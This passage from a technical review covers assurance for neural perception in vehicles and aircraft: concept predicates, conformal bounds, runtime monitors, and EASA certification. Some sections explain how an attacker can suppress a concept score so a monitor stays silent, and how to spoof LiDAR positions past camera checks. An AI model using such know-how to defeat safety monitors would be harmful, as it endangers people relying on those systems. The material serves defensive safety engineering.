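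Limiting the number of concepts stops a model from passing the answer through hundreds of meaningless scores, but it does not guarantee that the remaining concepts are free of leakage. With only two classes, one leaky score is enough to convey the answer. The CLIP and Grounding DINO models in the table already favoured decisions based on few concepts, but still leaked heavily on CelebA.

### How far do a few expert labels go?

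The most direct way to correct wrong concepts is to have people label some of them. Debole and colleagues (2026) combine a small number of expert labels with a vision model's embeddings, using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts from similar examples and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. An image whose embedding is close to those of several images labelled "red" gets a high, confident score for "red", while an image far from every labelled example gets an uncertain score. The method starts with 40 labelled images and adds labels in five rounds of 60, choosing the concepts with the most uncertain scores.

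The table gives average F1 scores for the concepts after 340 labelled images. The Gaussian process used CLIP embeddings.

| Images | Share labelled | Best model without expert labels | Ordinary bottleneck, 340 images | Gaussian process, 340 images | Ordinary bottleneck, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d | 0.7% | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| CelebA | 1.4% | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
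| Skin lesions | 4.8% | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| CUB | 7.0% | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

This is strong evidence that a modest amount of expert labelling helps. The largest gain over the models without expert labels was on Shapes3d, where disentanglement also improved, from 0.28 to 0.81. With embeddings from DINO, a vision model trained without labels, a plain linear classifier did about as well as the Gaussian process on CelebA and the skin lesions.

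The method's scores were also much better calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.02 to 0.04 on all four collections, compared with 0.32 to 0.41 for the bottlenecks trained on every expert label. This matters for monitors that use concept scores as probabilities.

However, an F1 score of 0.67 for skin lesions is far below what a medical safety argument would need. Using all the labels gave a slightly lower score, so more labels of the same kind may not be enough. Labelling 340 images can also be more work than it sounds, since marking all 112 concepts in that many bird photographs takes about 38,000 separate judgements. A project with a dozen safety-critical concepts would need far fewer.

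The study does not report a measurement of leakage. On the bird data, the new method identified species better than the fully labelled bottleneck, with an F1 score of 0.80 compared with 0.69. The difference may come from CLIP's richer embedding, but leakage could also contribute, so a team that adopts the method should measure leakage.

### The objection from causal abstraction

Labels show whether a concept map gives the right output, but not whether the network uses the concept. To find out whether it does, researchers often use causal abstraction, which tests whether a network carries out a particular algorithm.

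Suppose a network receives four items and has to decide whether "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" are both true or both false. An obvious algorithm computes these two truth values and compares them. To test whether the network does the same, researchers choose a map that divides the values in a hidden layer into parts, one for each truth value. They run the network on one input, replace one part with the corresponding part from another input, and check whether the output matches what the algorithm would give after the same replacement.

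Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this test is empty if the map can be as complicated as the researchers like. Under five assumptions, some map matches any network to any algorithm for the same task:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs produce different values in every layer.
- Every layer can take values that lead to each possible output.
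- The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

The second assumption explains much of the result. If every input produces a unique activation pattern in a layer, a complicated enough map can identify the input from that pattern and compute whatever the algorithm would have computed. The researchers then attribute to the network a computation that the map performs.

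The experiments go further than the theorem by including networks that cannot solve the task. On the equality task, a flexible map reached over 80% agreement with a network whose weights were random. The team also tested whether Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters could name the recipient in sentences about one person giving something to another. With a flexible map, untrained, randomly initialised models agreed perfectly with an algorithm for this task.

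A flexible concept map could therefore find "pedestrian" in a network that has never learned about pedestrians. Con_spec does not prevent this, because it accepts any function as a concept map. The objection doesn't apply to a separate stop-sign detector, because nobody claims that such a detector reveals what the driving network has learned.

The usual reply is to allow only simple maps, such as the linear classifiers and affine maps that most of the methods here use. Results from Sutter and colleagues support this restriction. In the largest Pythia model, linear maps came close to perfect agreement only at the end of training, and their agreement rose with the model's accuracy. A linear map's success is therefore much better evidence about the network than a flexible map's.

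Simple maps can also miss concepts, because there is growing evidence that networks encode some of them non-linearly. In the third layer of the equality-task network, agreement dropped sharply with linear maps but was still nearly perfect with a flexible one. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow, and earlier debates about classifiers on hidden layers never settled the question.

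An assessor can still prefer simple maps, because missing a real concept is less serious than inventing one. If a linear map misses a concept, the team loses a predicate and has to find other evidence, whereas if a flexible map invents one, the team may prove a safety rule about something the network does not represent. The team should choose the type of map before looking at the results and, as with sparse autoencoders, repeat the procedure on a copy of the network with random weights.

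### Changing the image on purpose

Editing an image can expose errors that are not visible in the car's decisions. To test for the swap, an engineer can add a pedestrian to a street scene without a red light and compare the concept scores before and after. If "red light" rises and "pedestrian" does not, the names are wrong, even though the car correctly stops. The same method can detect a map that scores junctions as red lights, provided the test images include junctions with green lights, and red lights away from junctions.

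Correcting a concept by hand inside a bottleneck is a weaker test. If someone changes "red light" to "pedestrian" in the swapped model, the decision is still "stop", so it does not reveal that anything is wrong. The steering experiments of Savietto and colleagues were more informative because the model had to name the new colour. They also moved the embedding along single directions, which made it unlikely that the map itself introduced the concept.

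An attacker can also change an image to raise or lower a concept score. The score comes from the same kind of arithmetic as a classification, so the methods that find adversarial examples work on it too. For a linear score s(z) = w · z + b, the embedding has to move by at least |s(z)|/‖w‖ to change the score's sign. In the earlier example, the score for "wheels" was 1 and w = (0.5, 1, 1) has length 1.5, so moving the embedding, which has length 3, by 0.67 can make the score negative.

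An attacker can usually do the most damage by targeting the concept in the "if" part of a rule. If the attacker suppresses "stop sign", the braking rule holds trivially, and a monitor that uses the same score raises no alarm. A separate detector makes the attack harder because one image has to make both networks fail, but an attacker who knows both networks can search for such an image.

The formula also suggests a defence. If a verifier can prove that no small change to the image moves the embedding by 0.67 or more, then no such change can remove the "wheels" concept. This is ordinary robustness verification applied to the concept score, and it has the same limits on network size. It also doesn't show that the score measures the concept it is named after, since a swapped "pedestrian" score can be robust too.

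### Models that report doubt about their concepts

When the rules and labels leave a concept ambiguous, the model should ideally express that uncertainty. A car trained only on stopping decisions has no basis for distinguishing a red light from a pedestrian. In a scene with one of them, it should output "50% red light only, 50% pedestrian only, so stop", which shows certainty about the decision but not about the concepts. An engineer could then see that the network should not be used in an ambulance, which may need to pass a red light but must still stop for a pedestrian.

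Ordinary training tends to prevent this output. Many systems treat concepts as independent, so if two concepts each have a 50% chance, the system calculates a 25% chance of neither and only a 75% chance of "stop". Training then pushes the network towards full confidence in one concept, right or wrong, because that raises the probability of "stop" to 100%. Van Krieken and colleagues showed in 2025, as Takemura and colleagues note, that the independence assumption stops models from representing this kind of uncertainty correctly.

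BEARS, a 2024 method, uses Bayesian estimation to help identify which concepts a model's shortcuts affect. Broadly, it combines several concept readers that fit the decisions equally well. If one reads the scene as a red light and another as a pedestrian, their disagreement shows which concept the training data did not determine. According to Marconato and colleagues, every shortcut in systems based on probabilistic logic is either a fixed remapping like the swap or a mixture of such remappings, so a suitable mixture can reveal which concepts are affected.

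The warning works only if the readers disagree. If they all started from the same pretrained encoder, they may all learn the same swap and assign the same wrong names with high confidence. When they do disagree, the engineer knows where to spend the labelling budget. For the car, a few labelled images of a red light without a pedestrian, and of a pedestrian without a red light, would be enough to tell which reader is right.

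## How does a checked rule support a claim about the whole system?

A campus shuttle bus may fail to stop in time even if its "pedestrian" predicate accurately indicates when pedestrians are present and a solver has proved that the network commands "brake" whenever the predicate is true. Premise 5, that a checked rule about a component supports a claim about the system, therefore needs evidence about the rest of the system, from the sensors to the brakes.

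### From the camera to the brakes

In an automated driving system, a camera records the street, a network turns the images into detections, and a program assembles the detections into a description of the scene. A planner decides what to do, and a controller converts the plan into steering and braking. *NeuroStrata* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes writing requirements for each level of such a system. The table pairs some of the paper's example requirements with failures they would not catch.

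| Step | Example requirement | Failure it would not catch |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Combined measurements are accurate to 0.1 metres | Glare hides a person completely |
| Perception | Lane boundaries match the map | The map is out of date |
| Scene description | Pedestrians and vehicles do not overlap | A pedestrian is missing from the description |
| Planner | The vehicle avoids obstacles within 2 metres | A pedestrian walks faster than the planner expected |
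| Action | The steering angle stays within physical limits | The brakes take longer to stop the vehicle on a wet road |

Information can also disappear between steps. If the network gives a 60% chance that a shape is a pedestrian, but the program only records objects above 70%, the planner receives a description of an empty road with no record of the uncertainty. Zheng and colleagues warn in their 2026 agenda that the reasoning can then be formally correct even though the scene description misrepresents the physical world. Errors can also occur after the reasoning, when a program converts a sensible decision into the wrong physical coordinates.

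### A contract for a pedestrian detector

Engineers use contracts to connect the steps. A contract states what a component guarantees if stated assumptions about its surroundings hold. The following is an invented contract for the detector on the shuttle bus.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Assumptions | It is daylight, without fog or heavy rain. The lens is clean, and the camera delivers ten images per second. The bus travels at no more than 8 metres per second. The pedestrian is at least half visible from 30 metres away. |
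| Guarantee | In at least 99.9% of such encounters, the detector reports the pedestrian within 0.3 seconds of the distance falling to 30 metres. The reported position is accurate to 0.5 metres. |
| When unsure | The detector reports "unknown" for the affected part of the road and gives the reason, such as a blurred image. The planner must treat that part as occupied. |

To use the guarantee, an engineer has to combine it with facts about the bus. A bus travelling at 8 metres per second and braking at 4 metres per second squared needs 8²/(2 × 4) = 8 metres to stop. If detection takes 0.3 seconds and the brakes need another 0.2, the bus covers 4 metres before it starts to slow down. Adding the position error of 0.5 metres brings the total to 12.5 metres, so the bus stops well before it reaches a pedestrian who is standing still.

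On ice, the same bus might brake at only 1 metre per second squared. It would then need 36.5 metres to stop and would hit the pedestrian, even though the detector met its contract. The contract for the brakes must therefore include an assumption about grip, and something else in the system, such as a temperature sensor or a rule against operating in frost, must ensure that this assumption holds. A person who steps out from behind a van 10 metres ahead is outside the detector's contract. The assurance case needs a separate argument for that situation, for example that the bus slows down beside parked vehicles.

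Zheng and colleagues want contracts to define the units, the coordinate system, how long a detection stays valid and what each confidence value means. Otherwise two components can exchange correctly formatted numbers and interpret them differently. A good contract also makes updates easier. If a team replaces the detector and shows that the new one satisfies the same contract, it does not have to verify the whole bus again.

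Engineers can also derive the assumptions by working backwards from the safety requirement. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes this for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway using a camera. The analysis models the controller and the aircraft, initially allows the network's position estimates to be arbitrarily wrong, and then derives what the estimates must satisfy for the aircraft to stay safe. However, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, point out that engineers cannot tell from contracts of this kind how safe the system is when the network breaks them. Every perception network sometimes breaks its contract, so engineers also need probabilities.

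### Why 99% per frame is not enough

A detector that is right on 99% of frames sounds reliable. But if errors in different frames are independent, the chance that it is right on all of 100 frames is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

At ten frames per second, this is ten seconds of driving.

Real errors are rarely independent. For example, a person in dark clothing who is missed in one frame will probably be missed in the next. Accuracy per frame therefore doesn't determine the chance that a whole run is correct. If 99% of frames are correct, the chance of 100 correct frames in a run is 99% when all the errors fall in the same 1% of runs, and zero in the worst case, when every run contains exactly one error.

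Some errors are also more dangerous than others. The bus travels 0.8 metres during a single missed frame, but 24 metres during 30 missed frames in a row. A useful bound therefore has to cover a whole run of frames, and someone has to work out how errors within that bound affect the vehicle.

Conformal prediction, which Kapoor and colleagues used for their more cautious distance thresholds, provides such bounds from recorded data. Here the score of each of N recorded runs is the largest perception error in it. For an acceptable failure rate α, the score Z of a new run satisfies

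P(Z ≤ k-th smallest score) ≥ 1 − α, where k = (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

The proof assumes only that the runs are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The new run is then equally likely to have any rank among all N + 1 runs. The errors can follow any distribution, and the network can be of any size. But runs recorded in June are not exchangeable with runs in January snow, and the formula's output does not show that the assumption has failed. Successive frames of one drive are not exchangeable either, so the calculation treats each whole run as one data point.

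A single bound for the whole run can be very loose, because one difficult time step sets it for all the others. Each time step can have its own bound instead, but the failure probabilities add up, so keeping the total at or below α over T steps allows each step only α/T. For 90 steps and α = 0.05, the formula needs at least 1,799 recorded runs to give a finite bound.

### Perception errors depend on where the system is

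Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, noticed that perception error often depends more on the system's state than on the time. A camera image blurs at high speed, for example, whenever that speed occurs. They describe the system by three equations:

y_k = g(x_k) + v_k, u_k = h(y_k), x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k)

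Here x_k is the true state at step k, g(x_k) is the quantity the network should estimate, and v_k is the error in that estimate. The controller h turns the estimate y_k into a command u_k, and the known physics f gives the next state. The camera and the network appear only through v_k, so the verifier doesn't have to analyse pixels.

The method divides the possible states into M regions and finds a conformal bound for the error in each, allowing a probability of at most α/M that a run breaks that bound. The probability that a run breaks any of the bounds is then at most α. A verifier calculates the reachable set for each step, which contains every state the system could be in if all errors stay within their bounds. A run can leave these sets only if it breaks a bound, so if the sets contain no unsafe state, a run of the whole system stays safe with probability at least 1 − α.

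Using more regions separates the difficult places from the easy ones, but each region must then meet a stricter standard. A search algorithm chooses the boundaries and gives extra weight to errors early in a run, because these have the most time to grow.

The team tested this on Mountain Car, a simulation in which a weak car must drive back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to get out. The network estimated the car's position from an image, while the controller received the true speed. The follow-up, *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025), added a simulated one-tenth-scale racing car that takes a corner using a laser scanner. The table compares the follow-up's smallest reachable sets with the smallest from an existing method whose bounds vary over time.

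| Measure | Bounds by region | Bounds by time |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car: total size of the sets | 4.360 | 5.508 |
| Mountain Car: largest set | 0.115 | 0.177 |
| Mountain Car: verification time | 256 hours | 48 hours |
| Racing car: total area of the sets | 2.456 m² | 2.469 m² |
| Racing car: verified distance from the wall | 20.95 cm | 19.82 cm |
| Racing car: verification time | 212.5 hours | 195.5 hours |

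The advantage is clear on Mountain Car, but the computation takes five times as long. The original study reported a larger advantage, with a largest set of 0.115 against 0.225 for the time-based method, but the latter improved to 0.177 when the follow-up gave it more data for tuning. On the racing car, the sets are practically the same size, and the verified distance from the wall increases by about a centimetre.

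The racing result covers 50 steps at ten per second, so more than 200 hours of computation verified five seconds of driving. Much of that time goes into branches, because the controller always steers fully left or fully right, and the verifier has to follow both whenever both are possible. Geng and colleagues merge similar branches to limit their number. Lowering the limit from 300 branches to 100 halved the time without reducing the verified distance, but lowering it to 25 cut the distance to 9 centimetres.

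In the Mountain Car experiment, Waite and colleagues blurred the images to simulate conditions that the network had not seen in training. They also blurred the recorded runs used to calculate the bounds. The experiment therefore shows that conformal prediction can handle a network working outside its training conditions, but not that the bounds still hold when conditions change after calibration. They leave the step from simulation to a deployed system to future work.

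### Guiding an aircraft along a taxiway

Another way to connect a network's errors to the system's behaviour is to model how often each error occurs. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this for an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. A 24-layer network called TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the line. The system fails if the aircraft moves more than 8 metres from the line or turns more than 35 degrees away from it.

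The team divided the distances into five ranges and the headings into "left", "straight" and "right". It then counted the network's answers on 11,108 images. The counts for heading were:

| True heading | Network answers "left" | "straight" | "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,010 | 91 | 0 |
| Straight | 2,139 | 4,748 | 148 |
| Right | 211 | 744 | 1,017 |

When the aircraft points straight ahead, the network is right in 4,748 of 7,035 cases, or 67.5%. Each row of counts gives the probabilities of the network's possible answers. Together with simple rules for the controller and the aircraft, these probabilities form a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities for the next step depend only on the current state. PRISM, a standard program for analysing such models, can calculate the probability of an error.

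Two steps can be calculated by hand from the published probabilities. The aircraft starts on the line, pointing straight ahead. The controller has a 26.6% chance of turning it right, mostly because the network mistakes "straight" for "left". The aircraft is then to the right of the line and pointing right, and the controller has a 3.7% chance of turning it right again, past the 35-degree limit. The probability of this path is 0.266 × 0.037, or about 1%. The corresponding path to the left is almost impossible because the network never mistakes "left" for "right" in these images, a difference that accuracy alone would not reveal.

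The team also added a runtime guard, a set of rules on the network's internal values that predict large errors. If an image fails the check, the system takes another, and after several failures in a row it aborts. About 82% of the images passed, and on these heading accuracy rose from 70% to 76%. In the two-step calculation, the guard lowers the probability of error from about 1% to 0.4%.

The model treats repeated checks as independent. With a failure rate of 17.9%, three failures in a row would then occur in only 0.6% of cases. But a low sun that spoils one image will probably spoil the next, so the system may abort more often than predicted. The Markov chain also treats the network's errors as independent, drawing a new one at random at every step, so it underestimates the danger of an error that lasts for several seconds.

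The probabilities also come from a limited sample. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the final result, but the method could not go beyond four steps within two hours. They also assume that the images are representative and that conditions do not change.

To examine the effect of changing conditions, Watson and colleagues grouped the images by lighting and built a separate model for each group. TaxiNet's accuracy for heading was 91.25% in bright light and 53.87% in the dark. The table gives the worst-case probability of an error within 40 steps, assuming at least a 90% probability that the aircraft starts centred and straight.

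| Lighting | Probability of an error |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| One model for all images | 30.7% |

The combined model overstates the risk in bright light tenfold and makes the dark look much safer than it is. An engineer can use the separate results to add "bright light" to the contract's assumptions, and can install a light sensor to check that assumption.

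Nobody knows in advance how often the light will change. Watson and colleagues therefore call a stretch of 20 steps in one condition a scenario and prove a rule for any sequence of them. Suppose that a certain condition φ on the aircraft's possible positions limits the probability of an error to ε in each scenario. Suppose also that φ holds again at the end of every scenario without an error. The probability of an error within k scenarios is then at most

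1 − (1 − ε)^k

The calculation is the same as for the 99% detector, but the scenarios need not be independent, because φ limits the risk of each new scenario whatever happened before. With ε = 0.01 in bright light, the bound reaches 63% after 100 scenarios. For any mixture of bright and dark, the team proved the rule with ε = 0.306, which gives a bound of 84% after five scenarios. These are upper limits, and Watson and colleagues advise against taking the exact figures literally because the models are coarse.

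The approach is fast because the program analyses each scenario once and then combines the results. Preparing all the TaxiNet scenarios took about 80 seconds, compared with 482 seconds for a direct analysis of one sequence of 64 scenarios. The approach also reveals weaknesses that an average would hide. A model racing car had a worst-case error probability of 6.9% on a circuit of four right turns and 33.8% on a circuit of four left turns.

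### Do two sensors describe the same scene?

The methods so far treat perception errors as accidents, but an attacker can choose an error that the system's own checks will accept. *Assured Autonomy with Neuro-Symbolic Perception* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) describes an attack on vehicles that combine a camera with LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses. The attacker falsifies the laser data so that a car appears nearer or farther away along the camera's line of sight. Since a camera does not measure distance directly, the false position still fits the image. The attacker can shift the car's apparent position by more than 40 metres while its outline overlaps the camera's detection by over 90%.

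Proofs of robustness to small changes do not help, because the change is large. The LiDAR network also works as designed, since it should recognise a car wherever the car is.

Hallyburton and Pajic propose comparing scene graphs, which list the objects in a scene and the relations between them, such as "van, in front of, truck". A vision-language model builds one graph from the camera image, using clues such as which object hides another. Fixed geometric rules build a second graph from the LiDAR positions. In a simulated scene with a car, a van, a bicycle and a truck, the two graphs agreed at first. After an attack moved the van, they disagreed about the van and the truck, which exposed the attack.

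This feasibility study is built around one representative scene, so it cannot establish how often the method works. An attack that moves a car from 20 to 30 metres away may leave every relation unchanged if the car does not pass another object. The vision-language model can also misjudge a relation and cause a false alarm.

A scene graph can also be checked against general knowledge, to reject impossible or implausible descriptions such as a boat in the middle of a motorway. But the boat may have fallen off a trailer, so a vehicle should respond to an implausible object by slowing down rather than deleting it from the scene.

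### The Foundation Model Assurance Stack and its fallback

Contracts, tests, proofs and monitors each cover part of the route from the camera to the brakes. In October 2026, Zheng and colleagues proposed the Foundation Model Assurance Stack as a way to organise them. In this design, foundation models help describe the scene and suggest plans but never have unrestricted control of the vehicle.

Three parts of the stack prepare evidence before the system is in use. The architecture makes the scene description and the contracts explicit. Testing searches for situations in which the system violates the contracts, including scenarios that language models reconstruct from traffic laws and accident reports. Verification proves properties of the components simple enough to allow it and derives rules for monitors.

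A fourth part, the runtime layer, follows the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001. The vehicle has two controllers. One is capable but unverified and may use foundation models. The other is simple enough to verify and only keeps the vehicle safe, for example by braking a bus or making a drone hover. A monitor decides how much authority the capable controller has:

- If a proposed action would break a safety constraint, a "shield" blocks or changes that action.
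- If the assumptions behind the capable controller fail, or uncertainty becomes too high, the monitor hands control to the simple controller.

This design is attractive because the system can stay safe even when the capable controller is wrong. Its safety depends on the monitor, the switch and the simple controller, which are much smaller.

The monitor must act while the simple controller can still succeed. If the bus needs 10 metres to stop, a monitor that reacts 9 metres from an obstacle is too late. One solution is to calculate reachable sets during operation, for the next few moments only, and switch to the simple controller before any of them includes a collision. Other thresholds, such as how much uncertainty to accept, have to come from tests. Zheng and colleagues stress that thresholds set this way provide empirical evidence, not formal guarantees.

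The fallback still depends on perception. If the pedestrian is missing from the scene description, the monitor detects no violation and leaves the capable controller in charge, just as the concept monitors missed people the network did not respond to. Giving the monitor its own sensor would help, such as a radar that detects any obstacle without classifying it. The simple controller's proof also relies on assumptions, for instance about road grip. And some systems have no safe state they can reach quickly. An aircraft that has just taken off, for example, cannot stop as a bus can.

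The stack is a research agenda, and the paper reports no experiments on a complete system. Earlier projects have demonstrated some of the parts, including a proof for a neural emergency-braking controller combined with a model of the car. Nobody has yet shown that the parts still work together when a real vehicle meets new conditions or receives an updated model.

### AI-written proofs for the surrounding software

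The monitor, the switch and most of the planner are ordinary software, and proofs about ordinary software have become much easier to produce. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic reports that Claude wrote machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs in the libraries. For comparison, experts needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of an operating system.

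Nobody has to trust the model that wrote such a proof, because a small independent program checks every step. Zheng and colleagues recommend this approach throughout the stack. A foundation model proposes a program, a contract or a proof, a checker accepts or rejects it, and the model uses the reported errors to try again. The remaining danger is a wrong specification. The checker will accept a valid proof that the bus brakes for every pedestrian within 3 metres, even if the engineers meant 30.

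As the surrounding software becomes easier to prove correct, a larger share of the remaining risk comes from the step where a network turns images into concepts. A proof can establish that the planner always brakes when "pedestrian" is true, but not that "pedestrian" is true whenever someone is in the road, because the concept has no formal definition to check against. A team with a limited budget should therefore spend less of it on proving the planner by hand and more on labelled images, independent sensors and tests of the concepts.

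### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues make a more ambitious proposal to apply proofs to AI systems in general. They call for a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier then has to prove that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least bound the probability of harm under that model.

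The taxiway analysis is a small example. Its world model contains 15 combinations of position and heading, rules for how the aircraft moves, and the probabilities of the network's errors. The specification sets limits of 8 metres and 35 degrees, and PRISM is the verifier.

Critics object that the world model cannot be verified. A proof can show that a conclusion follows from a model, but checking that the model fits the world requires observation. In the taxiway results, for example, the probability of an error ranged from 3% to 55% depending on which photographs supplied the error rates, even though the network, the controller and the method of analysis stayed the same. A user could not tell from the calculation for bright light that night had fallen. Learned world models do not solve this problem, and Waite and colleagues note that the validity of such models in the real world is also in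 question.

Engineers can reduce the problem by giving the model a range of error rates wide enough to cover day and night, rather than a single rate. A monitor can also compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to the fallback when they diverge. These methods work best when a few measurable quantities determine safety, as they do for an aircraft on a taxiway. They are much harder to apply to an assistant that writes emails and gives advice, because the assistant's effects depend on how people respond, and no one has a reliable mathematical model of that.

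Zheng and colleagues consider verifying unrestricted general-purpose models a long-term challenge, and argue that deployment need not wait for it. They would start with tasks whose results an independent program can check, then combine verified parts into complete vehicles, and only later attempt proofs about foundation models.

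## What would safety-critical domains require of such evidence?

An assurance case succeeds only if a regulator or an independent assessor accepts it, and each industry has its own rules about acceptable evidence. Many date from when people wrote all safety-critical software line by line. Standards bodies are now adding rules for learned components. The new rules tend to specify what a developer must show but not how. Developers can therefore offer concept-based evidence, but assessors don't have to accept it.

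### Aviation: linking requirements to software

DO-178C, the main international standard for aircraft software, sorts software into levels by the worst effect a failure could have. At levels A to C, developers must link every requirement to the code that implements it, and every piece of code back to a requirement. The links from code to requirements reveal code that no requirement calls for. Developers must also write tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code those tests run. The table shows the coverage required at each level and the failure targets that guidance for large passenger aircraft sets for each kind of effect.

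| Worst effect | Level | Target per flight hour | Code the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | 10⁻⁹ | Every condition, shown to affect its decision independently |
| Hazardous | B | 10⁻⁷ | Every outcome of every decision |
| Major | C | 10⁻⁵ | Every statement |
| Minor | D | 10⁻³, for reference only | No set amount |

In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers from two helicopter makers and an avionics company, explain why neither links nor coverage works for a neural network. Nobody can link a requirement to individual weights, because people cannot interpret the weights. Coverage is too easy to achieve because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100%. Counting only strongly activated neurons does not solve this. Zheng and colleagues cite research in which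 higher neuron coverage did not necessarily reveal more faults.

Concept predicates can restore part of the forward link because they connect a written requirement to the tests and rules that use it. Mavridou and colleagues designed REACT to generate test cases from each formal requirement and record which requirement each test came from, with the testing objectives of DO-178C in mind. They note that the standard was not designed for neural networks but remains mandatory for the ordinary software around them.

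The backward link is harder to restore. A predicate for "wheels" explains only one direction in an embedding of perhaps 512 numbers. The nearest substitute is the erasure test of Canizales and colleagues, which can show that a network relies on something outside the list of concepts. In ordinary software, a developer could then delete the unwanted code, but a network has no equivalent passage to delete.

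The tools used in concept methods may also need checking. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) argues that whether an AI-based tool needs qualification should depend on how people use its output. The tool may not need qualification if someone independently verifies all of its output, but it should meet a standard that matches the risk if a safety-related activity relies on unverified output.

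By this test, a developer could use CLIP for debugging without qualifying it, as long as a person examines every image it flags. But if the developer used CLIP to report that 5,000 unlabelled test images show rain, and nobody had looked at those images, the developer would have to show how often CLIP is wrong about rain, which requires labelled images. Labelling a random sample may be enough, so the method can still save work, but less than its advocates suggest.

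### How far are concept errors from the failure targets?

The targets in the table apply to failures of aircraft functions. For software, DO-178C requires more thorough development at the higher levels rather than a failure rate. But a perception network makes errors at a measurable rate even if its code has no bugs, so the safety assessment has to account for that rate.

Suppose an aircraft comes across an obstacle on the taxiway once in 1,000 flight hours, and that missing it would be catastrophic. To meet the target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the "obstacle" predicate may miss at most

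10⁻⁹ / 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶

or one obstacle in a million. In the study by Debole and colleagues, the best automatic labeller for bird photographs missed 10% of the concepts present. An obstacle predicate with that error rate would miss 100,000 times too many.

A second safeguard relaxes the requirement on the predicate. If a radar misses one obstacle in 10,000, and its misses are independent of the camera's, the predicate can miss 1% of obstacles and still meet the target. But heavy rain might make both sensors miss an obstacle. If this happens in one encounter in 100,000, these shared failures alone cause 10⁻⁸ missed obstacles per hour, ten times the target. Two concept readers attached to the same encoder would be even more likely to fail together, since both depend on what that encoder represents.

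Testing alone cannot demonstrate such low rates. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that λ is at most 10⁻⁹, a team needs

T ≥ 3 × 10⁹ hours

without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year would take 1,000 years. A concept rule proved for a small region of embeddings does not shorten this much, because the proof neither establishes that the concept is right nor covers most of the images the aircraft will receive.

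For failures with major rather than catastrophic effects, the target is 10⁻⁵, and the predicate in the example could miss 1% of obstacles and still meet the target without a second safeguard. That error rate is plausible for a concrete concept in good conditions, and a few hundred failure-free encounters are enough to test for it. Concept-based evidence is therefore most realistic for functions at levels C and D, where regulators are also prepared to start.

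### What EASA and the FAA want from learned components

In a March 2024 concept paper, EASA set out objectives for machine learning that assists people or works with them. EASA bases these objectives on "learning assurance", meaning evidence that the developer has found and corrected errors in the data and training. The table matches some of the objectives with evidence that concept methods might supply.

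| EASA's objective | Possible concept-based evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the trained model against its requirements | Tests or local proofs of rules such as "obstacle implies stop" | Whether "obstacle" tracks obstacles |
| Monitor whether inputs are within the operational design domain | Predicates for fog, darkness or snow | Unusual conditions that nobody named |
| Indicate the level of confidence in each output | Calibrated concept scores | Calibration in new conditions |
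| Explain the model to developers and investigators | The concepts present in each decision | Whether the network used those concepts |
| Provide quantifiable bounds on performance with new data | None directly | The entire objective |

Concept methods would contribute most to the second objective, because the developer can check predicates for weather and lighting against independent sources such as weather reports. The last objective requires statistical evidence. Conformal bounds could contribute to it, but they don't require named concepts.

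EASA's examples of ways to explain networks that process images include pictures of what a network's filters respond to and saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that influenced an answer. Concept maps are not among them, but EASA describes its examples as illustrative and expects new techniques to emerge. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) also notes that EASA does not specify which tools and processes developers should use. An applicant may therefore propose a concept map but must convince EASA that it works.

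EASA will initially reject applications whose machine-learning parts include items at level A or B. It also does not allow developers to assign these parts a lower level on the grounds that other parts of the system might catch their errors. A monitor and a verified controller, as in the fallback designs in the previous section, can therefore make the whole vehicle safer, but they would not entitle the developer to provide less thorough evidence about the network.

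EASA has since begun to turn its guidance into rules. In November 2025, it published a Notice of Proposed Amendment with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which respond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the specifications to individual areas of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA was still working on this step in September 2026.

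In June, EASA (2026) opened a draft of its next concept paper for comment. The draft extends the guidance to systems that operate with no person present and to symbolic AI. The second extension is relevant to neuro-symbolic designs because the 2024 paper covered only machine learning. EASA had already noticed that aviation's high safety standards were leading some applicants to return to knowledge-based methods.

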